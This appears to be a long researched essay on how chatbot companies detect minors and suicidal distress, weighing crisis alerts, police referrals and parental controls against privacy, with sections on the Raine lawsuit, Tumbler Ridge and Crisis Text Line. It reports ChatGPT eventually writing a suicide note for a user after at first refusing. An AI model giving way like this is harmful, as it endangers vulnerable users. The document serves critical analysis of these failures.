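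Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts. OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager unlinks them. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older. If the teenager is actually younger, OpenAI tells them to verify their age, and the parent can send a new invitation. Both steps depend on the teenager, who may not want to restore the controls.

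To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent account. Testers played teenagers who openly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. The parent accounts received no alerts. The institute received four alerts in longer tests, which ran for weeks on other accounts. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one alert came three hours after the first crisis-level message and another came three days after it. After the launch, two alerts each came within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says.

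OpenAI disputes this. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's claim that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. OpenAI told the institute that it takes about three hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others for less, but did not say how many of each. The delay could explain much of the pattern, since the accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks. A cleaner test would link new accounts a day in advance and then send one explicit disclosure. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who sets up the controls on the evening they become worried can't count on an alert that night.

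### Choosing the protective setting when age is uncertain

OpenAI says it defaults to a safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information. The argument for this rule is that an adult placed in the teen version will probably notice and can correct the mistake, while a teenager placed in the adult version has little reason to report it.

Someone who registers as an adult doesn't start in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI told Fried that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks. During that time, users have some added content protections, though weaker ones than teenagers get.

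The Youth AI Safety Institute tested several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework, puberty and needing a parent's permission, and said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. The accounts might have moved later, since seven days is well within OpenAI's two weeks, but the test shows that a user can tell ChatGPT they are 13 and still be in the adult version days later.

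OpenAI says it deliberately requires several signals. That makes some sense, because an adult might type "I'm 13" while writing dialogue or asking a question for a child. But the company could apply the full teen protections after such a statement while it waits for more evidence.

The system's threshold partly determines how many adults it mistakes for teenagers and how many teenagers it mistakes for adults. In the example below, whose figures are all invented, a service has 100,000 accounts belonging to teenagers and 900,000 belonging to adults. Its model scores each account from 0 to 1, with higher scores for users who seem younger, and the service moves every account at or above the threshold into a teen version.

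| Threshold | Teenagers missed | Adults misclassified | Share of accounts moved that belong to teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25,000 | 9,000 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 36,000 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 42% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 protects 15,000 more teenagers and misclassifies 27,000 more adults, or just under two adults for each teenager. Lowering it to 0.3 protects another 7,000 teenagers but misclassifies another 99,000 adults, about 14 for each teenager. Preferring protection favours a lower threshold, but how low it should be depends on how much the teen version helps a teenager and how much trouble it causes an adult. Reducing both kinds of error at once would require a better model or better signals.

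On its age prediction pages, OpenAI acknowledges mistakes but gives no error rates. The only public figure appears to come from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays the report, the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 100 million underage users each week, about 12 million would be misclassified. There seems to be no corresponding figure for adults placed in the teen version, so it's impossible to tell whether the 12% reflected a weak model or a high threshold. OpenAI may have changed either since.

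### The privacy cost of correcting a mistake

An adult who wants to leave the teen version has to verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Users can cover the ID number, but their name, date of birth and photo must be visible.

OpenAI says that Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of verification and that OpenAI never receives either. OpenAI does receive and store the user's date of birth or an age prediction, which is more than the yes or no that TechRadar described when the system was new. Correcting a mistaken age prediction can therefore leave OpenAI with a more reliable record of the user's age.

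TechRadar quoted Reddit users who objected to this, including one who would rather cancel their subscription than send a selfie. These complaints show that some adults feel strongly about it, but not how many adults the system misclassifies.

Verification is usually optional, and an adult can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on. But OpenAI stops predicting a user's age only after they verify it, and some accounts don't have that option. A person who dislikes having software infer their age from their habits may therefore have to show a company their face or passport to stop it, which is a lot to ask of someone who chose a chatbot to stay anonymous. Users can also email OpenAI to object to the use of their data for age prediction.

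### Age checks at Anthropic and Character.AI

Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, so it has no teen version to move minors to. Users affirm that they are adults when they set up an account. If someone gives an age under 18 in a conversation, classifiers flag it for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that the user is a minor. In December 2025, Anthropic was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age in conversations.

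A single statement can therefore start a review at Anthropic, while ChatGPT requires more evidence. The consequence at Anthropic is also more severe, because a 16-year-old who mentions their age while asking Claude for help could lose access to it. A 16-year-old who knows this has a reason not to mention their age, and Claude's reply may then be less suitable for them.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November but let them keep using other features. It planned to identify minors with its own age model and outside tools, including Persona. Open-ended chat is the main reason people use the app, so an adult misclassified as a minor has more reason to verify their age on Character.AI than on ChatGPT, where they would lose only some role play.

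### Whether teenagers should have access

When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky supported having a separate version for minors but wanted evidence that it worked (*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*). They asked how well OpenAI detected teenagers who gave a false age or weren't logged in, how many families had linked accounts, and how often alerts failed. They also pointed out that parental controls on social media don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Bonifacic (2026) reported a similar view, that OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted.

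In October the Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s, after testing more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm, and clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. It was less reliable at directing teenagers to help. Psychiatrists had identified 201 test prompts that called for a crisis resource. Among replies to these, the share that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, and the share that offered any crisis or medical resource fell from 77% to 74%. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, hotline mentions fell from 88% to 77%. However, the share of replies to the 201 prompts that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

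OpenAI replied that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both findings could be correct, because the institute scored replies to a fixed set of prompts, while OpenAI's figure also depends on how many real teenagers wrote and what they said. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen settings may not have caused the decline. Common Sense Media lists both Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the institute's funders and says that the institute has complete editorial independence.

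Another of the institute's complaints shows how safety and privacy can conflict. A tester described symptoms of psychosis, then called it a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. The institute wants OpenAI to treat such requests as relevant to safety rather than as routine edits. But many users, including teenagers, would reasonably expect a chatbot to delete something when asked.

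The institute's main recommendation is that OpenAI keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), published before the assessment, compares keeping teenagers away from AI to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. It also reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity.

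A ban would still depend on knowing who is a teenager. Some teenagers would register as adults, and in the institute's tests such accounts kept their adult settings even after a week of obvious clues. The institute proposes that OpenAI treat everyone as underage until they verify that they are adults. At the hypothetical service with a million accounts, all 900,000 adults would then have to prove their age before they could use the chatbot at all.

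## The case for detecting distress and acting on it

Many bereaved families, suicide prevention groups and clinicians believe a company that can see a crisis should respond to it. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, so the company may be the only one able to notice. It already processes every message to produce a reply. Offering help has few downsides, and someone may die if the company misses a real case. On this view, a company that could respond but doesn't has made a choice and should be held accountable for it.

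The case for acting on signs of distress is strongest for mild responses, such as offering a helpline or replying more carefully. It is weaker for alerting someone else, because that relies on a prediction and can itself cause harm.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, best friend and therapist had not known how bad things were. Months later, the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT.

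Rottenberg had mostly used ChatGPT for things like recipes and cover letters, but she had also instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry. She told Harry that she was having suicidal thoughts and that they were getting in the way of her recovery. ChatGPT called her brave for sharing this, advised her to see a professional and make a safety plan, and gave her the 988 number. It initially refused to write a suicide note, but eventually wrote the one she left for her parents.

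ChatGPT responded to Rottenberg's distress roughly the way a crisis banner would. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a nonprofit for people with suicidal thoughts, read the log for NPR and thought this wasn't enough, because ChatGPT answered Rottenberg's request without responding to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first and explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist about them. A chatbot could ask about that without anyone else learning what the user had said.

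Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, decided against a lawsuit and is campaigning for regulation and changes in the AI industry. She faults ChatGPT for never assessing how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide and for not challenging her harsh view of herself. She also believes that without the chatbot, more of this distress would have surfaced in her daughter's relationships with people. If that's right, OpenAI was more than a bystander, because its product had taken the place of people who might have helped. But nobody can know whether Rottenberg would have told them. Reiley and Whiteside both describe her shame, which might have kept her silent anyway.

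Rottenberg had also told the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to anyone else, the Buffalo television station WKBW reported. Anyone who thinks OpenAI should have alerted her family must therefore think it should have overridden an adult's explicit request.

Her secrecy may have been extreme, but confiding in a chatbot is common. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* cites a 2025 survey in which a third of teenagers who used AI companions had discussed important or serious matters with them instead of with people. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people feel they can't turn to one another because they think they are a burden, a belief that is a warning sign for suicide.

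### The Raine lawsuit

The Raine family makes the most detailed claim that OpenAI detected a crisis and failed to act. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image that Adam Raine sent from September 2024 until his death the following April. It flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content; 181 of them scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory also held his age and that he had described the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". The lawyers allege that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations or sent them to human reviewers, and chose not to.

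These numbers are damaging almost regardless of where OpenAI set its threshold. Even a threshold of 90% would have produced 23 flags. A single high score might come from a song lyric or a short story, but hundreds of flags over several months from a 16-year-old are much harder to dismiss. But according to the complaint, a photograph he sent on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk. A system that scored only that image would not have flagged it, even though the earlier messages made its meaning plain.

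The lawyers' claim that OpenAI could have intervened is only partly supported by their comparison with ChatGPT's refusals to reproduce copyrighted books. In their examples, ChatGPT declines one request, and in one of them it immediately offers to help with something else. The examples show that OpenAI can make ChatGPT refuse a request, but not that it was ending conversations over copyright while letting the ones at issue continue.

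The family also alleges that OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules. According to the complaint, in May 2024 the company replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to quit the conversation. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. A summary of the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), describes this as a move from a theory of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct. If the family can prove it, OpenAI chose not to act. But an instruction to keep talking to a suicidal person isn't obviously a bad one, since the harm the family describes came largely from what ChatGPT went on to say.

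OpenAI responded in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

Much of this defence is compatible with the complaint. ChatGPT may have urged Raine to get help a hundred times while a separate system flagged 377 messages and nobody told his parents. But if OpenAI is right, Raine repeatedly got the least intrusive response, which is a problem for the view that such responses are enough. His case would then mainly support more intrusive measures, such as having a person read the conversation or contacting the family.

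No court had decided between these accounts when OpenAI filed its answer. That filing is the latest well-documented step in the case, and it's unclear how far it has progressed in the year since.

In addition to damages, the Raines' suit called for mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations in which a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI has since introduced age prediction and parental alerts, but it has not made age verification mandatory for everyone.

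In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits by families against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The announcement opens with a quote from a parent who blames the fact that OpenAI "is allowed to talk to children". The parent is objecting to children using the product at all, which better detection wouldn't necessarily address. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in the same week. Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. Because the states' suits cover a variety of alleged violations, they are clearer evidence that state officials want OpenAI to answer for its conduct than that they support any particular way of handling distress.

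### What a good response would involve

If responding does little harm and missing a case can be fatal, the threshold for responding should be low, but how low depends on the response. Suppose, with invented figures, that a death counts as 1,000 units of harm, an unneeded banner as 1 and an unneeded police visit as 100. If both responses always prevented the death, a banner would be worth showing when more than one flagged person in 1,000 would otherwise die, and a police visit would be worth making when more than one in ten would. If the banner worked for only one in 50 of the people in danger, its threshold would rise to one in 20. It therefore makes sense to offer a response to nearly everyone only if it works reasonably well and does little harm.

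The Jed Foundation, a US nonprofit that has worked on suicide prevention among teenagers and young adults for more than two decades, wants companies to do much more than show a phone number. Its first demand is "Do not bypass signals of distress." It says chatbots should detect acute distress and connect the person directly with someone at a crisis service who can take over (a "warm hand-off"). They should also guide young people through safety planning in the moment, offer one-tap contact with parents or counsellors, and check in 24 to 72 hours later. According to the foundation, some evidence from outside chatbots supports this kind of follow-up message.

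Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, made a similar request, telling NPR that she wants companies to work with services such as 988 so that a trained person could join the conversation and ask what is going on. She called OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature a small step in the right direction, but objected that it puts the responsibility back on the user.

People who want companies to act disagree on whether a chatbot should end the conversation. The Raines' lawyers argue that a reasonable system would have suggested help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. The Jed Foundation wants chatbots to interrupt any talk of methods and redirect users to real-world help every time, but it criticises platforms for "abandoning or shutting them out". A chatbot could refuse to discuss the dangerous subject but keep talking to the person until someone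 else takes over. That is difficult to build, and few crisis services could handle all the users a sensitive classifier would send them.

The foundation also wants to stop companies from monetising young people's emotional data, using it to target them or personalising the product around their crisis signals. Read literally, this would rule out some of its own proposals, since it wants guardrails to tighten as a user becomes more vulnerable. The sensible reading is that companies may use these signals to protect users but never for growth. Even then, a company that checks in on a user three days later has to keep a record for those three days. The foundation asks companies to publish how often they block suicide prompts and how often users reach 988 or make a safety plan, which would help outsiders judge whether keeping such records helps users.

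### The comparison with clinicians

People often compare chatbot companies with therapists, who can break confidentiality when a life is at risk. The best-known rule of this kind, usually called the duty to warn, goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows or should know that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable steps to protect that person. When patients endanger only themselves, clinicians generally rely on separate exceptions to confidentiality, which leave more to their judgment.

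The comparison with clinicians is only partly convincing. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that clinicians accept a duty of care, with enforceable legal limits on when and how they act, and use structured methods to assess risk, such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which gives different providers a common language for severity. A therapist who decides to call somebody has usually met the patient and asked follow-up questions, and knows the patient's history and probably their address. A company's reviewer has only text from a stranger who may not have given a real name.

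Clinicians are also accountable for their mistakes and can lose their licences. Chatbot companies' duties are still uncertain. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. So it would be odd to let companies disclose conversations as therapists can without holding them to the same obligations.

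But these differences don't excuse a company from acting. ChatGPT had the information that Rottenberg was suicidal, while her therapist, who had the training, relationship and legal duties that ChatGPT lacked, had no idea.

Chatbots may be better compared to gatekeepers, the suicide prevention term for ordinary people who learn to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. During Saltz and Leibowicz's consultations, one participant asked whether chatbots might play this role. A gatekeeper doesn't need to predict an attempt or break a confidence. A chatbot in this role would provide much of what Whiteside found missing in Rottenberg's conversations, but the comparison does little to justify calling the police.

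### When companies call the police

OpenAI's August 2025 policy allowed police referrals for threats to others but not for self-harm. The following month, OpenAI made an exception for minors. If a young user showed signs of distress, it would try to contact the parents, and if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities, according to *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects "imminent harm" from user*.

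The rule on threats to others came under pressure after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, in February 2026. Police alleged that an 18-year-old had killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her account the previous June without telling the police. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had reviewed her activity and some had wanted to contact Canadian law enforcement, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC.

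OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the company's decision in a letter to the Canadian government. Reviewers had not found the credible and imminent planning that OpenAI's threshold required. The company had since made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer an account even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred this account. O'Leary dates the work on these changes to "several months ago", so OpenAI had apparently begun loosening its rule before the shooting. After meeting Canadian ministers, it also promised a direct point of contact for the country's police and regular checks of its detection thresholds.

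This is probably the clearest example of a failure to act that was a choice, since people at OpenAI read the conversations and decided what to do. Banning the account enforced the company's rules but didn't protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge. The user also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had released her name. But hindsight makes it easy to judge the decision harshly. To judge it fairly, we would also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed whose owners never hurt anybody, and the company hasn't published that number.

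In April 2026, OpenAI said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. It had previously said only that it might. For users at risk of self-harm, OpenAI says it provides crisis resources, encourages them to contact professionals or loved ones and, in the most serious cases, advises them to seek emergency help. It neither repeats nor withdraws its earlier statement that it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a change for adults, so its policy still treats a threat to someone else very differently from a threat to oneself.

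One reason for that difference is that the potential victim of an attack hasn't confided in anyone and can't protect themselves from a plan they don't know about, whereas a suicidal user can be asked what help they would accept. Another is that police visits can go badly. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that active rescue is especially fraught for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. Meta plans to contact emergency services, so it appears willing to take that risk.

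OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown and no figure for an earlier quarter, so it's impossible to tell how much difference the looser criteria made or how many referrals prevented harm. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027. It also said that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. The Raines had asked for a similar measure in conversations about suicide methods.

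Anthropic has also reported users to the police over threats to others. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two cases and criticizes the company for publishing no threshold for such decisions. In August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later said he had been joking, and police had not arrested or charged him as of early September. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida wrote that she would attack a sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

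## The case for observing and keeping less

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compares a single chat thread to a handwritten diary because of the intimate details it can expose. Users seem to agree. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, which ranked them above emails and social media posts. On average, respondents doubted that the conversations would stay private, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

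Privacy scholars, civil-liberties groups and some mental health researchers conclude that companies should infer less from chatbot conversations and keep less of them. This follows the principle of data minimisation, which is to collect and keep no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. They worry that a company may infer a health condition the user never mentioned, that strangers may read the conversation, that courts, police, insurers or thieves may obtain the records, and that data collected for safety may be used for other purposes.

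Few advocates of keeping less data want a chatbot to ignore a suicidal message. For example, Ryan McBain, a researcher at the RAND think tank, studies how chatbots answer questions about suicide. In 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, he recommended privacy standards under which companies would not retain data about users' mental health or profile them around it. But in RAND's podcast interview *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* (2026), he wanted a classifier to flag people who are actively suicidal, so that staff could review the case and perhaps contact a parent. Staff can't review a conversation that the system has deleted, so the two recommendations are compatible only if the company keeps flagged conversations briefly and then deletes them.

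### Contextual integrity

Much of this thinking draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued in 2004 that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. She called this contextual integrity. *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026) gives the standard example: a patient may appropriately tell a doctor about an illness, but that doesn't make it appropriate for an employer to know.

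The theory describes any flow of information by five features: the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions under which it is shared, called the transmission principle. A therapist's duty of confidentiality and a promise to delete something after a week are both transmission principles. Changing any of the five features can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

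When someone types "I've been thinking about ending it" into a chatbot, the kind of information is clear and the sender is also its subject, but the recipient is harder to identify. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they told chatbots about their disabilities. The interviewees applied two different standards to the same disclosure, depending on whether they pictured an assistant that wouldn't judge them or a company that would hold their data. Whether they told a chatbot more or less than they would tell a person also depended on which one they pictured. The study is small and wasn't about suicide, but someone who confesses despair to a chatbot is likewise telling both the assistant and the company.

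The transmission principle can change too, without the user doing anything. Taheri and colleagues argue that when a chatbot has memory, a remark made for one purpose persists and can surface anywhere. Their interviewees liked not having to repeat themselves, but disliked it when their disability came up in conversations where it didn't belong. OpenAI's safety summaries also carry disclosures forward, although the company limits how long the summaries last and what they are for.

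Contextual integrity helps separate responses that people tend to lump together. A crisis banner appears only to the person who wrote the message. An alert to a parent adds a recipient the teenager may not have had in mind. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature also adds a recipient, but one an adult user has named in advance, so the information flow follows a rule the user accepted.

However, the theory doesn't determine which norms a chatbot should inherit, and much of the disagreement is about that. People use chatbots both as a diary and as a therapist, sometimes on the same night. If the norms of a diary apply, nobody else should ever read the two o'clock message, whereas therapy allows exceptions to confidentiality when a life is in danger.

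Survey evidence is also inconclusive. Tran and colleagues asked each participant to judge 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. The recipients included a hospital, an insurance company and a government agency, and the purposes ranged from assessing mental health to personalising advertising. Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details affected how appropriate the sharing seemed, but the recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect. This seems to conflict with contextual integrity, under which one would expect more tolerance for a hospital than for an insurer. Participants may have disliked all sharing, as the researchers suggest. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that users will accept disclosure because it is meant to help them. However, no scenario involved sharing conversations to save the user's life, which might have changed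 some answers.

### Inferring what the user never said

A system that connects a request about rehoming a dog with an earlier remark about despair may conclude that the user is preparing for suicide, even though the user hasn't said so. In *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson points out that detecting risk requires inferring someone's mental health from behaviour and context. Some US states treat such inferences as protected health data.

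Ogbogu describes how little text a language model may need to infer personal details. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 correctly placed a Reddit user in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there. Rights to see, correct or delete personal data do little to help here, because people can't easily contest an inference they don't know about.

Inferring that someone is suicidal can harm them even when the inference is correct, because the company then knows something they chose not to tell it. If the inference is wrong, a healthy person may have a record as a suicide risk. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. Saltz and Leibowicz write that even clinicians disagree about the extent to which they should assign risk levels, partly because people labeled "high-risk" may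 suffer undue harm within the mental health system once they are no longer in acute distress.

This objection is weak when a user has plainly written that they want to die, because the system has almost nothing to infer, but it is much stronger against systems that combine hints from weeks of use. Companies are building those systems to catch what a single-message filter misses, so privacy and sensitivity conflict most in the cases that are hardest to detect.

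Companies also store health information without being asked. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries automatically, and 35% of the users had entries containing health-related information.

### Strangers reading the conversation

Some people tell a chatbot about their despair because they don't want any person to know. If the message triggers human review, an employee or contractor may read it along with the surrounding messages, which might include an account of an affair or a complaint about a named boss. Someone who texts a helpline, by contrast, knows that a person will answer.

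False alarms make this worse, because people in no danger lose some privacy and gain nothing. A company could still defend the practice, since a stranger reading a short story does far less harm than a missed suicide, but it would have to know its detector's positive predictive value to make that argument properly.

Reviewers can also bring in other strangers, such as the police. Saltz and Leibowicz heard in their consultations that some people with experience of suicidal crises avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold. For them, a reviewer who can call someone is a step towards that outcome. Whether this stops people from confiding in chatbots is an empirical question. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a legal study of how conversations leave a user's control, notes that the criteria, volumes and error rates of police referrals are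 almost entirely hidden from the public. Its examples include an armed police call-out in Strasbourg.

Removing human reviewers wouldn't necessarily improve privacy. If a company sent its alerts automatically, no stranger would read users' conversations, but the company would tell more parents and friends about crises that didn't exist. How often a flag leads the company to contact someone else matters more for privacy than the number of reviewers.

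### Records that others can obtain

EFF argues that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, the police and private litigants will eventually demand it. This has already begun. In December 2025, according to Christakis, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Within three months the demand had expanded to include another 108 million. The conversations were de-identified, but most belonged to people who had nothing to do with the case.

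People can also face demands for their own chatbot conversations in a divorce or employment dispute. US law doesn't protect these conversations the way it protects those with a doctor or lawyer. *AI Law Center* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Orrick, reports that in *United States v. Heppner* a federal judge refused to treat a defendant's exchanges with a chatbot as attorney-client communications. According to Best Lawyers, the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's ChatGPT history became public in Maine in autumn 2025.

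Those demands concerned particular people or a particular lawsuit. EFF also worries about "reverse" warrants, which police have used to make search companies identify everyone who typed a certain phrase. With a similar warrant, police could ask a chatbot company to identify everyone who had mentioned a subject. EFF wants companies to hold less data, fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with any demand and publish how many they receive.

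Stored chats can reach outsiders without a warrant, through theft or a company's mistake. Tran and colleagues note that the chatbot provider WotNot left more than 340,000 files of private chats exposed in an unprotected cloud system in 2024. The following year, researchers found that Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently shared, some containing medical records. The evidence on insurers is thinner, as there seems to be no public case of one obtaining a chatbot's crisis flags, although insurers have wanted similar data from a helpline.

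A crisis flag adds to these risks because it is easy to use. A lawyer in a custody dispute might need days to read a parent's chats from the past year and would then have to argue about what they meant. A list of the dates on which a company's software flagged that parent as suicidal would take a minute to read, and a judge might give it more weight than it deserved.

But such records can also help users and their families. In their complaint, the Raines use OpenAI's moderation scores to argue that the company had ample warning about their son. Their case would have been harder to make if OpenAI had discarded every score within seconds. Data minimisation can therefore make companies harder to hold accountable. A company could reduce this problem by publishing overall figures and keeping detailed records for a short, fixed period, but bereaved parents may not find the conversations until after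 the records have been deleted.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

In Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights nonprofit, warned that without strong privacy protections companies would find it hard to resist making money from what chatbots know about people. Meta, Google and OpenAI are exploring advertising on their chatbots. None of this shows that a company has used a crisis flag to sell anything, and the nearest precedent involves a charity.

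Crisis Text Line, a US nonprofit, has supported people in crisis by text message since 2013. In January 2022, the Politico reporter Alexandra Levine revealed in *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions* that a company called Loris.ai was using a repackaged version of the helpline's data to create and market customer service software. Loris had advertised the connection, saying that intelligence from nearly 200 million messages was at the core of its AI, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

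A few days later, danah boyd (2022) explained in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* how this had happened. She was a founding board member and had spent her career studying technology and privacy. The helpline first stored conversations out of necessity, because counsellors handed texters over to one another and texters often came back hours or days later. It then used the stored conversations to improve counsellors' training and, when too many people wrote at once, to work out who was in the most physical danger and should go first. Next, it gave vetted researchers controlled access to data stripped of identifying details.

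Crisis Text Line's board turned down insurers and others who wanted its data. But the helpline needed money, and its founder proposed a business that would train companies' staff in the skills its counsellors had learned. Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in the new company, Loris, and gave it access to data on terms modelled on the agreement with researchers. boyd voted for this, hoping that teaching more people these skills would reduce the need for crisis lines. She later wrote that she would have voted against it had she known what she knew by 2022.

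The story is persuasive because nobody in it set out to exploit suicidal people. The board included an expert on this problem, and it refused to sell data outright. But the data had already been collected, and each new use resembled the one before it. A company with investors and large computing bills would face more pressure to find new uses for its stored data.

Crisis Text Line initially defended itself by saying it had anonymised the data and that every texter received and consented to its terms. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, questioned whether people in crisis could give meaningful consent. boyd had never expected texters to read the terms. The privacy group EPIC (2022) objected to any commercial use of the messages, however thoroughly the helpline had anonymised them, and quoted the charity's 2016 promise: "no commercial use. Never ever ever."

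In 2018, however, EPIC had supported the helpline's application to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for a status that would let it obtain the location of texters' phones in emergencies. A phone's location is more revealing than a scrubbed transcript, and using it can bring the police to someone's door. Contextual integrity explains why a privacy group could accept the more intrusive use of data and reject the milder one, since a crisis line exists partly to find people in danger and not to improve a retailer's customer service.

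On January 31, 2022, Crisis Text Line announced in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had ended its arrangement with Loris and asked the company to delete the data. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything* reported that the decision followed a request from the FCC. The helpline also added a short, plain summary to its terms. Loris had not accessed the data since early 2020, so the public learned of the practice about two years after it had stopped.

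In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, the charity's chief executive, Trujillo (2025), wrote that the charity had gained nothing financially from the relationship and had never monetised personally identifiable information. It still uses anonymised conversations for research, and texters can have their data deleted by texting DELETE. Trujillo disclosed past work for an investor in Loris.

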